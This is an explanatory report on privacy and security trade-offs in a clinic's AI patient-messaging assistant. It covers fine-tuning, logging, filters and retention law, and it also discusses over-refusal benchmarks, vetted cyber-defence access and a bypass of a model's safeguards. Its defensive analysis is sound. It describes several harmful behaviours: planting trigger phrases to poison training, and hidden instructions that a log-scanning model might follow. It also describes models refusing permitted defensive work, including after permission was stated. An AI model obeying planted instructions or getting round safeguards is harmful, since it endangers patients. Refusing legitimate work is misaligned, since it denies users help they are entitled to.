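The medical director proposes fine-tuning the assistant's model, which means continuing its training on the clinics' own examples. She would use three months of messages, about 180,000, 3,600 of them urgent. She hopes to reduce the number of urgent messages that the assistant files as routine, which is now seven a year.

In the grid, the proposal helps the first objective, at least for most patients. The benefit is doubtful for patients who write in the clinics' second language, because only about 180 of the urgent messages are in that language.

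Fine-tuning harms the second objective, keeping records confidential. The clinics planned to stop leaks by letting the assistant open only the sender's record. Fine-tuning puts pieces of other patients' messages into the model, where that limit has no effect. A draft reply could then contain another patient's phone number or diagnosis even if the assistant opened only the sender's record.

Training on patients' messages also weakens the fourth objective, that outsiders can't control the queue. Anyone can write to the clinics and so add to the training data. Someone who sent 50 messages pairing an odd phrase with severe chest pain could teach the model to treat the phrase as urgent, and then use it whenever they liked. The compliance manager would also have to update the data protection assessment, because the clinics would be using patients' messages for a new purpose.

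The obvious remedies have side effects too. Removing unusual messages before training would catch some of the planted ones. Duddu and colleagues report that when developers remove the most exposed records and train again, the model memorises others. They also report that such cleaning tends to discard records from minorities. At the clinics, it might remove many of the messages in the second language. Adversarial training could make membership inference easier. It would also be difficult to combine with differential privacy because both act during training, so the supplier would need a method designed for the two together.

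Differential privacy alone is the most promising option, if the supplier offers it for fine-tuning. The clinics must then ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single messages, it weakens quickly for patients who write often, because the privacy budget for a patient with k messages is kε. With ε = 1, ten messages raise the factor from e^1 ≈ 2.7 to e^10 ≈ 22,000, which is practically no protection. The clinics should ask for a guarantee that covers everything a patient has written.

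They should also test the result before any patient's message reaches the new model:

- To test for membership inference, they keep 1,000 messages out of the training data and see how well an attacker can tell them from 1,000 that were in it. If he identifies 60 of the training messages at the cost of ten false accusations, his ratio is six to one. A true ε of 1 would allow only about 2.7 to one, so the supplier would have some explaining to do.
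- To test for memorisation, they add a few invented patients with invented phone numbers to the training data and try to get the model to repeat them.
- To test the ranking, they compare missed urgent messages before and after fine-tuning, separately for each language.

The clinics could also avoid most of the conflict by having nurses and speakers of the second language write several thousand realistic messages for training, separate from those they write for testing. The training data would then contain no real patients for membership inference to expose, and outsiders could not plant examples in it. Invented messages are probably less varied than real ones, so they may improve the ranking less. The clinics can check this by fine-tuning on the invented messages and running the ranking test before they use any real patient's messages.

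## When monitoring and record keeping conflict with privacy

The clinics' grid should also include monitoring the assistant after launch. Noticing a misfiled message or a hidden instruction requires records of what the assistant read and did. Such records can provide non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough to defeat a denial. Of the two main threat catalogues, STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a protection, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat because people sometimes need to be able to deny what they said or did.

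### Who should be able to deny what

Most of this contradiction disappears once the analyst writes down whose action each record would prove. A nurse who sends a reply acts for the clinics and can harm a patient, so the clinics need evidence of who sent it. The same applies to the assistant's bookings. A teenager who asks about contraception has no power over anyone, and lasting proof that she asked could hurt her if a parent obtained it.

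In other cases both needs apply to the same message. When an impostor writes in a patient's name, the clinics have to trace the message, but the evidence they use would also identify an honest patient. Patients sometimes need proof too, for example to show that they sent a message about chest pain at nine when no one read it until four.

The clinics can give her that proof without keeping her words. Their software computes a hash of the message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. It then signs the hash and the time with the clinics' digital key and sends her the result as a receipt. If she later produces the message and the receipt, anyone can check that they match. The hash should also cover a random number, included in the receipt, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by trying likely wordings. A receipt could endanger a patient whose partner reads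 her phone, so she should be able to decline it.

Staff also have a privacy interest. A log kept to prove who sent a reply also shows how many drafts each nurse handled in an hour, and a manager might start using it to judge the nurses' work. The clinics should write down which uses of the log they allow before anyone wants to use it for something else.

### What prompt logs do and what they expose

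A prompt log stores the text that enters a model, usually with the output. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and their context, recording who or what took each action, and marking when untrusted data influenced an output. It argues that some failures are inevitable in a complex system and that visibility often determines whether they stay contained.

These logs help the clinics detect abuse that is visible only across many messages. If five letters in a week contain the same invisible sentence, someone is probably testing the assistant, though each letter alone might look like a formatting error. The logs also help the clinics investigate incidents. When the man with chest pain finds no free appointment, the clinics can check the text to see whether a hidden instruction or an out-of-date hospital letter caused the appointment he needed to go to someone else. They need to know this before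 they choose a remedy.

Logs can also serve as legal evidence, but a log that an administrator can quietly edit proves little. A common protection is to chain the entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, H computes a hash and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the chain so far. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who saved a recent hash elsewhere can detect the change. Such a chain seems to rule out deletion, which privacy law may require. The clinics can avoid this by storing the text and its random number separately and putting only the hash in the chain. They can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

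Prompt logs expose more than the messages themselves. The assistant's prompt includes the patient's history and earlier messages, so a patient's second prompt repeats her first message, the third repeats both, and so on. After n messages the log holds

n(n + 1)/2

copies, or 55 after ten messages. If the clinics deleted one message from her record, it would remain in every later prompt. A log should therefore contain the new message and a reference to the version of the record that the assistant read, without another copy of the history.

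The log also gathers patients' words in one place, and the rule that the assistant may open only the sender's record does not protect them there. Security staff and outside contractors may read the log even though they do not treat patients. Hidden instructions also remain in the log, so if the clinics use another AI model to search it for attacks, that model may follow them.

### Event records and message text

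Much of the conflict comes from failing to separate two kinds of data in a log, event records and message text. An event record lists the time, a code for the patient, the model's version, the urgency rank, the records opened, the bookings made, and who sent the reply. Message text is what people and the model wrote. Many questions can be answered from the event record alone.

| Question after an incident | Can an event record answer it? | Does the investigator need the text? |
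|---|---|---|
| When did a clinician open the message? | Yes | No |
| Which records did the assistant open, and what did it book? | Yes | No |
| Who pressed send, and had that person changed the draft? | Yes, if the software compares the draft with the reply | No |
| Did the letter contain a hidden instruction? | Only if a filter noticed it at the time | Yes |
| Did the assistant invent a medical history? | No | Yes |
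| Why did a message about chest pain rank as routine? | Partly, since it shows the model version and the records read | Yes |

Event records are still personal data. An entry showing that a patient wrote to an addiction clinic at two in the morning reveals something about her health, even if it contains none of her message. The clinics should store the table that links codes to names separately from the records and let only a few people open it.

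### What the two laws require

If the assistant is a high-risk system, the AI Act will require logs. Three articles of the Act and two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR are relevant here.

| Provision | Who must act | Requirement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
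| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation | Whoever decides why and how to use the data | Hold only the personal data that the purpose requires | None stated |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | The same | Keep data in a form that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires | None stated |

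*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a guide to the Act and the GDPR from the privacy association IAPP, explains the tension between the two laws. It describes the Act as a product safety law with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects fundamental rights directly. A product safety engineer wants records in case something goes wrong, while a data protection officer wants a reason for keeping each one.

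The texts conflict less than this suggests. Under Article 12, as reproduced in *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it once it is in use, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not expressly require a copy of every prompt.

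It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that match faces against a database. *Article 12 Record Keeping*, an online guide, gives these as the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data for which the search led to a match. So even for this sensitive use, the minimum includes input data only when the system finds a match. The clinics could similarly keep the text only of messages that a filter flags.

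Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both show that the six-month minimum also has an exception where other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data protection law. But the GDPR names no shorter period, so the clinics have to work out for themselves what the exception permits. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data. That is sound advice for event records, but if the clinics applied it to all text, they could use a duty to record events as an excuse for storing everything.

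It is harder to say whether stored text counts as part of the log. If the assistant automatically saves every prompt, a regulator could regard the prompts as automatically generated logs and object when the clinics delete them after 30 days. The clinics could reply that the event records satisfy Article 12 and that the text is stored separately for a different purpose. They should document this reasoning before launch. They should also not treat 180 days as six months, since six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

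Official guidance on the overlap is late. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor said that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines, which they expected later that year. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but no draft appears to have come out by early December.

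The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a version for public consultation, concern the collection of training data, but their advice can be applied by analogy to logs. They recommend setting precise criteria for what to collect, filtering out certain kinds of data, and using pseudonymisation or synthetic data after collection. At the clinics, a filter could remove phone numbers and addresses from text before it enters the log, since few investigations need them.

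The other document, an EDPB (2026) consultation report on online platforms, records support for the Board's view that a company's "legitimate interest" may justify voluntary searches for illegal content. To rely on this ground, an organisation must have a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. This ground would not be enough for the clinics, because health data need a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks.

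### The court order that preserved deleted chats

A court can override the retention period a company has promised its users. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement, and they wanted chat logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of its logs. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

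By May OpenAI had still not told Wang whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) therefore ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

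OpenAI then objected to the district judge, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

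Both sides had reasonable arguments. If people with something to hide delete more chats than others do, the remaining chats are a biased sample. A company that may delete chats freely can also destroy evidence against itself. But the order covered deleted chats about illnesses, marriages and other matters unrelated to newspapers, and the users who wrote them were not parties to the case.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains how the order affected customers. The company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days and text that businesses send through its programming interface after 30 days. The order suspended these deletions for consumer chats and for ordinary business use of the interface. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored. A clinic without such an agreement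 would have had any patient messages it sent through the interface preserved for the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that already saved logs remained accessible and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI said in October that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

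In a separate dispute over disclosing the logs, Stein upheld orders on 5 January 2026 requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. This was at most about 0.1% of the tens of billions of chats the company keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

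Removing names protects people only partly, and removing more makes the evidence less useful. The publishers allege that OpenAI's sample contained so many redactions that it was unusable, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it is protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

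The case adds a threat to the clinics' register, that a court in another country orders the supplier to keep or disclose patients' text. A contract that promises deletion after 30 days doesn't remove this threat. Most of it is removed if the supplier stores nothing, though a court could still try to order the supplier to change this in future.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

The second OpenAI case concerns what a company should do with what its monitoring finds. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada over violent content, and the company banned the account. It considered telling the police but decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for a referral at the time. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then contacted the police.

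Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. In a letter to them later that month, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would refer the account to the police if it discovered the same activity today. It had also found a second account belonging to the shooter, so the ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT.

The safety argument for a referral is that the company had a warning more than seven months before the deaths, and trained staff had looked at it. Police may hold other information, such as earlier visits to a home or a record of weapons, that shows an ambiguous chat to be urgent. A company that waits for proof of an imminent plan withholds the warning from the people best placed to judge it. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

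Part of the privacy argument is that when few users are dangerous, even an accurate detector flags mostly people who are not. Suppose that 100 of 100 million users are planning serious violence, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It then flags about 10,090 people, of whom fewer than 1 per cent are dangerous. Human review can remove many of the mistakes, but lowering the threshold for referral still sends police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. Some of those visits could go badly, particularly for people in a mental health crisis. If users expect such visits, those who most need help may stop writing about their problems.

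OpenAI had already found the chats, so more logging would not have settled the dispute. It lacked a rule that everyone could defend afterwards. The clinics need such a rule too, because patients will write about self-harm and violence at home. The clinics should establish in advance which clinician reads such a message, how quickly, and when the law allows or requires that clinician to tell someone outside the clinic.

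At least 225 days passed between the ban and the shooting, so a company that deleted flagged text after 180 days would have had none of it left to give the police. A fixed retention period suits most flags, but staff should be able to extend it for a case that still worries them if they record a reason and set a review date.

### Monitoring with less text

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to delete text sooner. If λ messages arrive each day and the clinics keep each for T days, they hold λT messages, so halving the period halves what a thief or a court can obtain. But the clinics may then have deleted a message before anyone discovers a problem with it. They can estimate how often this would happen by checking their own files for how many past complaints arrived within 30, 90 and 180 days of the message concerned.

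Keeping only flagged text for longer makes the log much smaller, but its usefulness then depends on how many attacks the filter catches. If the filter catches 80 per cent, the text of one in five attacks is deleted along with the ordinary messages, and those are the cases the clinics most need for improving the filter. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged messages for the same period would let the clinics estimate how many attacks the filter misses.

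Aggregated analysis looks for patterns across conversations without showing staff individual ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its topic, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few different users, and a model does a final check for private information that the earlier steps missed.

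Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It also helped the company find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. But the test measured how well Clio recovers common topics, and an attack on the clinics may come from one person. The minimum group size that protects patients would also hide a single letter containing an invisible instruction. Clio could show the clinics that many patients were complaining about bookings, but it could not identify the message that gave away an urgent patient's appointment.

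Clio's protections also lack a mathematical guarantee, since they rely on models following instructions to omit private details. Urania, a related system that Google researchers proposed in 2025, offers such a guarantee through differential privacy. In both designs the provider's computers process readable text, so neither protects stored text from an intruder or a court order.

A customer can use confidential computing to prevent the provider from reading text at all. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, which encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 processors slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7 per cent. But the protection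 depends on the hardware. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, although they needed physical access to the machine.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a single machine by splitting the data among several computers, none of which can read it alone, but this is much slower. PUMA, a system from 2023, needed about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion parameters. At that speed, a reply of 150 tokens would take about twelve and a half hours, too long for a patient with chest pain to wait.

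| Method | Who can still read the text | Measured or calculated performance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all text after 30 days | Authorised staff, for 30 days | 60,000 messages held at the clinics' volume | Problems that surface later |
| Keep flagged text longer | Authorised staff | Depends on the share of attacks the filter catches | Attacks the filter missed, once the ordinary text has gone |
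| Aggregated analysis (Clio) | The provider's systems; analysts see only groups | 94 per cent accuracy on invented conversations | Single or rare events |
| Confidential computing | The customer, but normally not the provider | Under 7 per cent slower for most typical queries | Abuse that only the provider could recognise |
| Splitting data among computers (PUMA) | The customer | About five minutes per token in 2023 | The same |

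A provider that can't read prompts can't compare attacks across its customers, so it may not notice that one attacker has sent the same letter to fifty clinics. The clinics lose less of their ability to detect attacks because they assemble the prompts themselves. They can run their own filter on the text before it goes out and send the provider only a warning about the pattern.

### Three options for the clinics

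The clinics consider three retention plans, all of which keep event records for at least six months. The figures include only messages whose text is in the log. The filter flags 22 messages a day, including attacks and messages from honest patients whose wording triggers it.

| Option | Calculation | Messages held |
|---|---|---|
| A. All text for 24 months | 2,000 × 730 | 1,460,000 |
| B. All text for 30 days, flagged text for 180 | 2,000 × 30 + 22 × 150 | 63,300 |
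| C. Event records only | None | 0 |

Messages deleted from the log remain in the patient record, where the clinics keep them for treatment. An investigator with a good reason could look up one patient's message there. Searching every patient's record for a suspicious phrase would be a new use of the data and need its own justification. The record also lacks the assistant's unedited drafts, and staff may remove an impostor's message from it when they correct the patient's history.

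Option A lets the clinics investigate almost anything from the past two years, but they could no longer examine the text behind an injury claim that arrived in the third year. A patient who learns that the clinics keep every word for two years may also leave out a drinking problem, and the clinics couldn't detect the omission from the logs. Option A holds 23 times as many messages as option B. Under the GDPR, the clinics would have to explain why they need an ordinary request for a repeat prescription in its twenty-third month, and saying that it might be useful is a weak justification.

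With option B, the clinics can investigate anything they notice within a month. Suppose a patient complains after 45 days that a reply revealed her pregnancy to her family. If no filter flagged the draft, the clinics can read the reply she received but can't compare it with what the assistant first wrote. Slow attacks are also harder to detect. If someone spreads 50 messages with the same odd phrase evenly over ten months, and the filter misses them, only about five are in the log at any time.

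Option B also limits testing, because 30 days of text contain only 1,200 urgent messages and the clinics' accuracy test needs about 3,000. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, a test on 1,200 messages would have a 30 per cent chance of finding no failures. The clinics would need to build the test set separately, with its own legal basis and tighter access. They should also let staff place a hold on the text of any message that a nurse moves from the routine queue to the urgent one, since the filter is meant to detect attacks and would not flag such a message.

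With option C, the clinics could still catch an attack that leaves unusual events, such as ten bookings from one message or an attempt to open another patient's record, but they would miss harm that produces ordinary events. If an out-of-date letter leads to one booking in the sender's own name, the event record looks the same as it would for a normal request. An invented medical history leaves no trace in the record. Reviewers could do the monthly check of 500 drafts for unwanted disclosures only if they read each draft on the day the assistant wrote it.

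The zero for option C also covers only the clinics' own log. A supplier that keeps text for 30 days would still hold 60,000 messages from the clinics' patients, so the clinics would need the supplier to agree to store none.

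## When protective filters and access limits block legitimate use

The filter that flags 22 of the clinics' messages a day can hold them back from the assistant as well as mark them for later study. This stops any instructions hidden in them from affecting the calendar, but an honest patient whose message looks suspicious gets no answer.

### How a filter delays urgent patients

Suppose two of the 2,000 daily messages are malicious. These are usually crude attempts to jump the queue and very rarely attempts to steal a record. The filter stops 95 per cent of malicious messages and wrongly stops 1 per cent of legitimate ones.

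| Messages | Number a day | Share stopped | Stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 1% | 20.0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1.1% | 21.9 |

Only about 9 per cent of the stopped messages are malicious, because harmless messages outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one.

Forty of the daily messages are urgent. If the filter holds 1 per cent of those too, it delays 0.4 a day, or 146 a year, compared with about seven a year that the assistant itself mis-sorts. The clinics' first objective allows about 15 late readings a year, and the filter would reach that limit in 37 days. A security report that gave only the filter's block rate, 95 per cent of attacks, would be accurate but would omit these delays.

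The true figure could be worse, because messages from people in pain can resemble attacks. A patient whose symptoms change might reasonably write "Ignore my last message, call me now", which is also the kind of wording that a filter for hidden instructions is meant to catch. The clinics should therefore measure separately how often the filter wrongly stops urgent messages.

Tuning the filter so that half of the messages it stops are malicious would not be enough to meet the limit. To reach that level, the filter could stop only about one harmless message in 1,050 while still catching 95 per cent of attacks. It would then hold 14 urgent messages a year, which, with the seven that the assistant mis-sorts, makes 21.

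A better remedy is to send every held message to a nurse, who reads it and makes any booking by hand. At three minutes per message, this takes 66 minutes a day, or about 400 hours a year. If she reads 19 out of 20 within half an hour, the filter would delay about seven urgent messages a year instead of 146. Adding the assistant's seven brings the total to the limit and leaves no margin, so the clinics would also need cover for her breaks and an alarm on messages that have waited 20 minutes.

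The nurse should not send held messages back to the assistant. More than nine in ten are harmless, so she would soon get used to releasing them, and one careless release would let an attack through. The clinics also need to keep the held text out of the part of the patient's record that the assistant reads, or a hidden instruction could remain there.

### Failing open or failing closed

Filters also crash or receive attachments they can't read. The system then either fails open and lets everything through, or fails closed and blocks everything. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails so that people can get out, while the lock on a drug storeroom should stay shut. If the only way out is through the storeroom, safety requires its lock to open and security requires it to stay shut.

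At the clinics' average traffic, a two-hour filter failure affects about 167 messages, three of them urgent. If the filter fails closed, the three urgent patients wait. If it fails open, the assistant reads all the messages unchecked, and roughly one such failure in six lets a malicious message through. Failing open looks better for accidental failures.

An attacker can change those odds by causing the failure, for example by sending very large attachments until the filter stalls and then sending a hidden instruction. Failing closed would block the instruction, but the attachments would then shut out every patient.

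The clinics can avoid the dilemma if delivery fails open for staff and fails closed for the assistant. When the filter stops working, messages should go to the ordinary inbox that the clinics already keep for outages, and the assistant should neither read them nor book anything. Staff would need five and a half hours to read 167 messages at two minutes each, so the clinics need three people free for those two hours.

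### Confirmation by habit

A system can ask a person to confirm an action instead of blocking it. Confirmation works against mistakes that are visible when the person is asked, such as a request to book six appointments in one name. It does not help when the assistant leaves an urgent message in the routine queue, because the assistant proposes no action to confirm. It is also weak against actions that look normal, such as a booking based on an out-of-date letter.

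People who approve requests by habit let even visible mistakes through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs commands on their computers, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That rate alone is little evidence of habit, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

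The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful at their jobs, but the setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, and did not report how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

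Too many permission requests can also lead people to abandon the protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue" and describes a setting that turns off every request. Anthropic later reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with that setting on.

Conditions at the clinics are similar. Their seventh objective is for staff to rewrite fewer than one draft in ten, so a nurse who meets it approves more than 90 per cent of drafts unchanged. Her approval is then a poor safeguard against a reply that contains another patient's results. Software can compare the names and record numbers in a draft with those of the patient who sent the message, and block the reply if they don't match. The clinics can reserve confirmation for rare actions, such as cancelling an appointment. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans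 it proposes but only 3 per cent of single commands, which suggests that people give larger decisions more thought, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Difficult cases can be returned to people when automatic checks block them. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A mistaken check then doesn't stop the work altogether, but the person approving actions has to be more alert than the testers were.

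### Harmless requests that models refuse

The supplier's model can also refuse a message that the clinics' own filter has passed. For example, it might refuse to answer a mother who writes "My son swallowed eight of my heart tablets, how many are dangerous?" because a poisoner might ask something similar.

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 5,914 prompts that earlier researchers had labelled harmless, sending each prompt once to each model. Two models from other companies judged every reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both classified it as one. The table shows results for four of the test sets. Its last column covers Claude Opus 5, the only one of the six models whose provider stopped a substantial share of prompts with a separate filter.

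| Test set | Harmless prompts | Refused by the model, lowest to highest of six | Stopped by the provider's filter, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |

These test sets consist of prompts that look dangerous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The rates also vary more between test sets than between models. A supplier could truthfully quote a figure below 1 per cent or above 15 per cent for the same model, and the clinics would learn little from either. The clinics should have nurses write a few hundred alarming but innocent messages and test with those.

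The last column matters when the clinics try to fix a refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals. The filter blocks these messages before they reach the model, so better instructions to the model can't help, and the clinics would have to raise the problem with the supplier. Automatic retries would not help much either, because Jordan found that a model that refused a harmless prompt once usually refused it again.

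If the clinics let patients speak to the assistant, they should repeat the test with recordings. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models on harmless spoken requests that sound harmful, and Gemini-2.5 refused 66.2 per cent of them on average. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background.

Explaining a request doesn't always prevent a refusal, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work, yet three models refused 12.2 per cent of them. The refusal rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing off ways into a system) and 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software. The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words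 such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others.

Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often, at 21.8 per cent against 11.6 per cent for those who did not. People may mention permission mostly when a request is delicate, which would explain some of the difference. But when the researchers removed these statements from the prompts and tried the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the wording itself seems to matter. The refusal counts include vague answers, and the models date from 2024, so today's rates could be quite different.

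Models understandably treat claims of permission as suspect, because an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) as easily as a defender can. Such a claim is useful only if someone checks it outside the conversation.

### Vetted access for cyber defenders

Developers have built such checks for their models that are best at hacking, and they have good reason to be careful. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's AI Security Institute watched two OpenAI models break into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although nobody had planted a way in. Defenders want the same skill so they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

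OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that verify people and organisations and then relax the restrictions for them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe the access tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations |
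| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Proving that flaws are exploitable, authorised attack tests | The same, with specially trained models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Identity checks; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, writing attack tools | Up to 75 users; decision in two weeks or more |
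| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |

OpenAI tested how often its models complete requests for advanced techniques such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 per cent with the usual filters and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue, which removes them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Removing the filters made almost no difference for Sol because the model itself still refused. With Opus 5, by contrast, the filter often blocked the harmless prompts that Jordan found hardest to get through. Approved defenders therefore need to know whether their access tier relaxes the filters, the model's own refusals, or both. OpenAI's test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps with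 routine defence.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still have allowed work blocked. It also requires participants to let it keep their data, with some exceptions, to watch for misuse. If the clinics' head of IT security joined to test the assistant against hidden instructions, she should use a separate account with invented patients, because the clinics don't want their supplier to store patient text. She should also apply before she needs access, since even two days is a long wait during an attack.

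Some designs avoid giving anyone direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the company's most capable model at the time on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model for an attack. This design suits a defender who wants repairs, but not one who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will pay to fix it. A person must also approve each repair, and this check becomes weak if the list is long.

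The published results are impressive but come mostly from the developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater privileges. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The security firm SpecterOps, an outside customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. These examples show what the models can do, but judging the vetting would also require knowing how many honest applicants the programmes turn away and how many approved users misuse their access.

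### The dispute over the limits

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government was concerned partly about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders use these to understand flaws and check repairs. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen the findings and argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

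The signatories mainly argued that limits hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to foreign models or tools without safeguards. This is persuasive for capabilities those alternatives already have. But if only the restricted model has a capability, the limit keeps it from attackers, at least until other developers catch up. Defenders can use that time to make repairs, so whether the limit was worthwhile depends on how many of them got access to the model in time.

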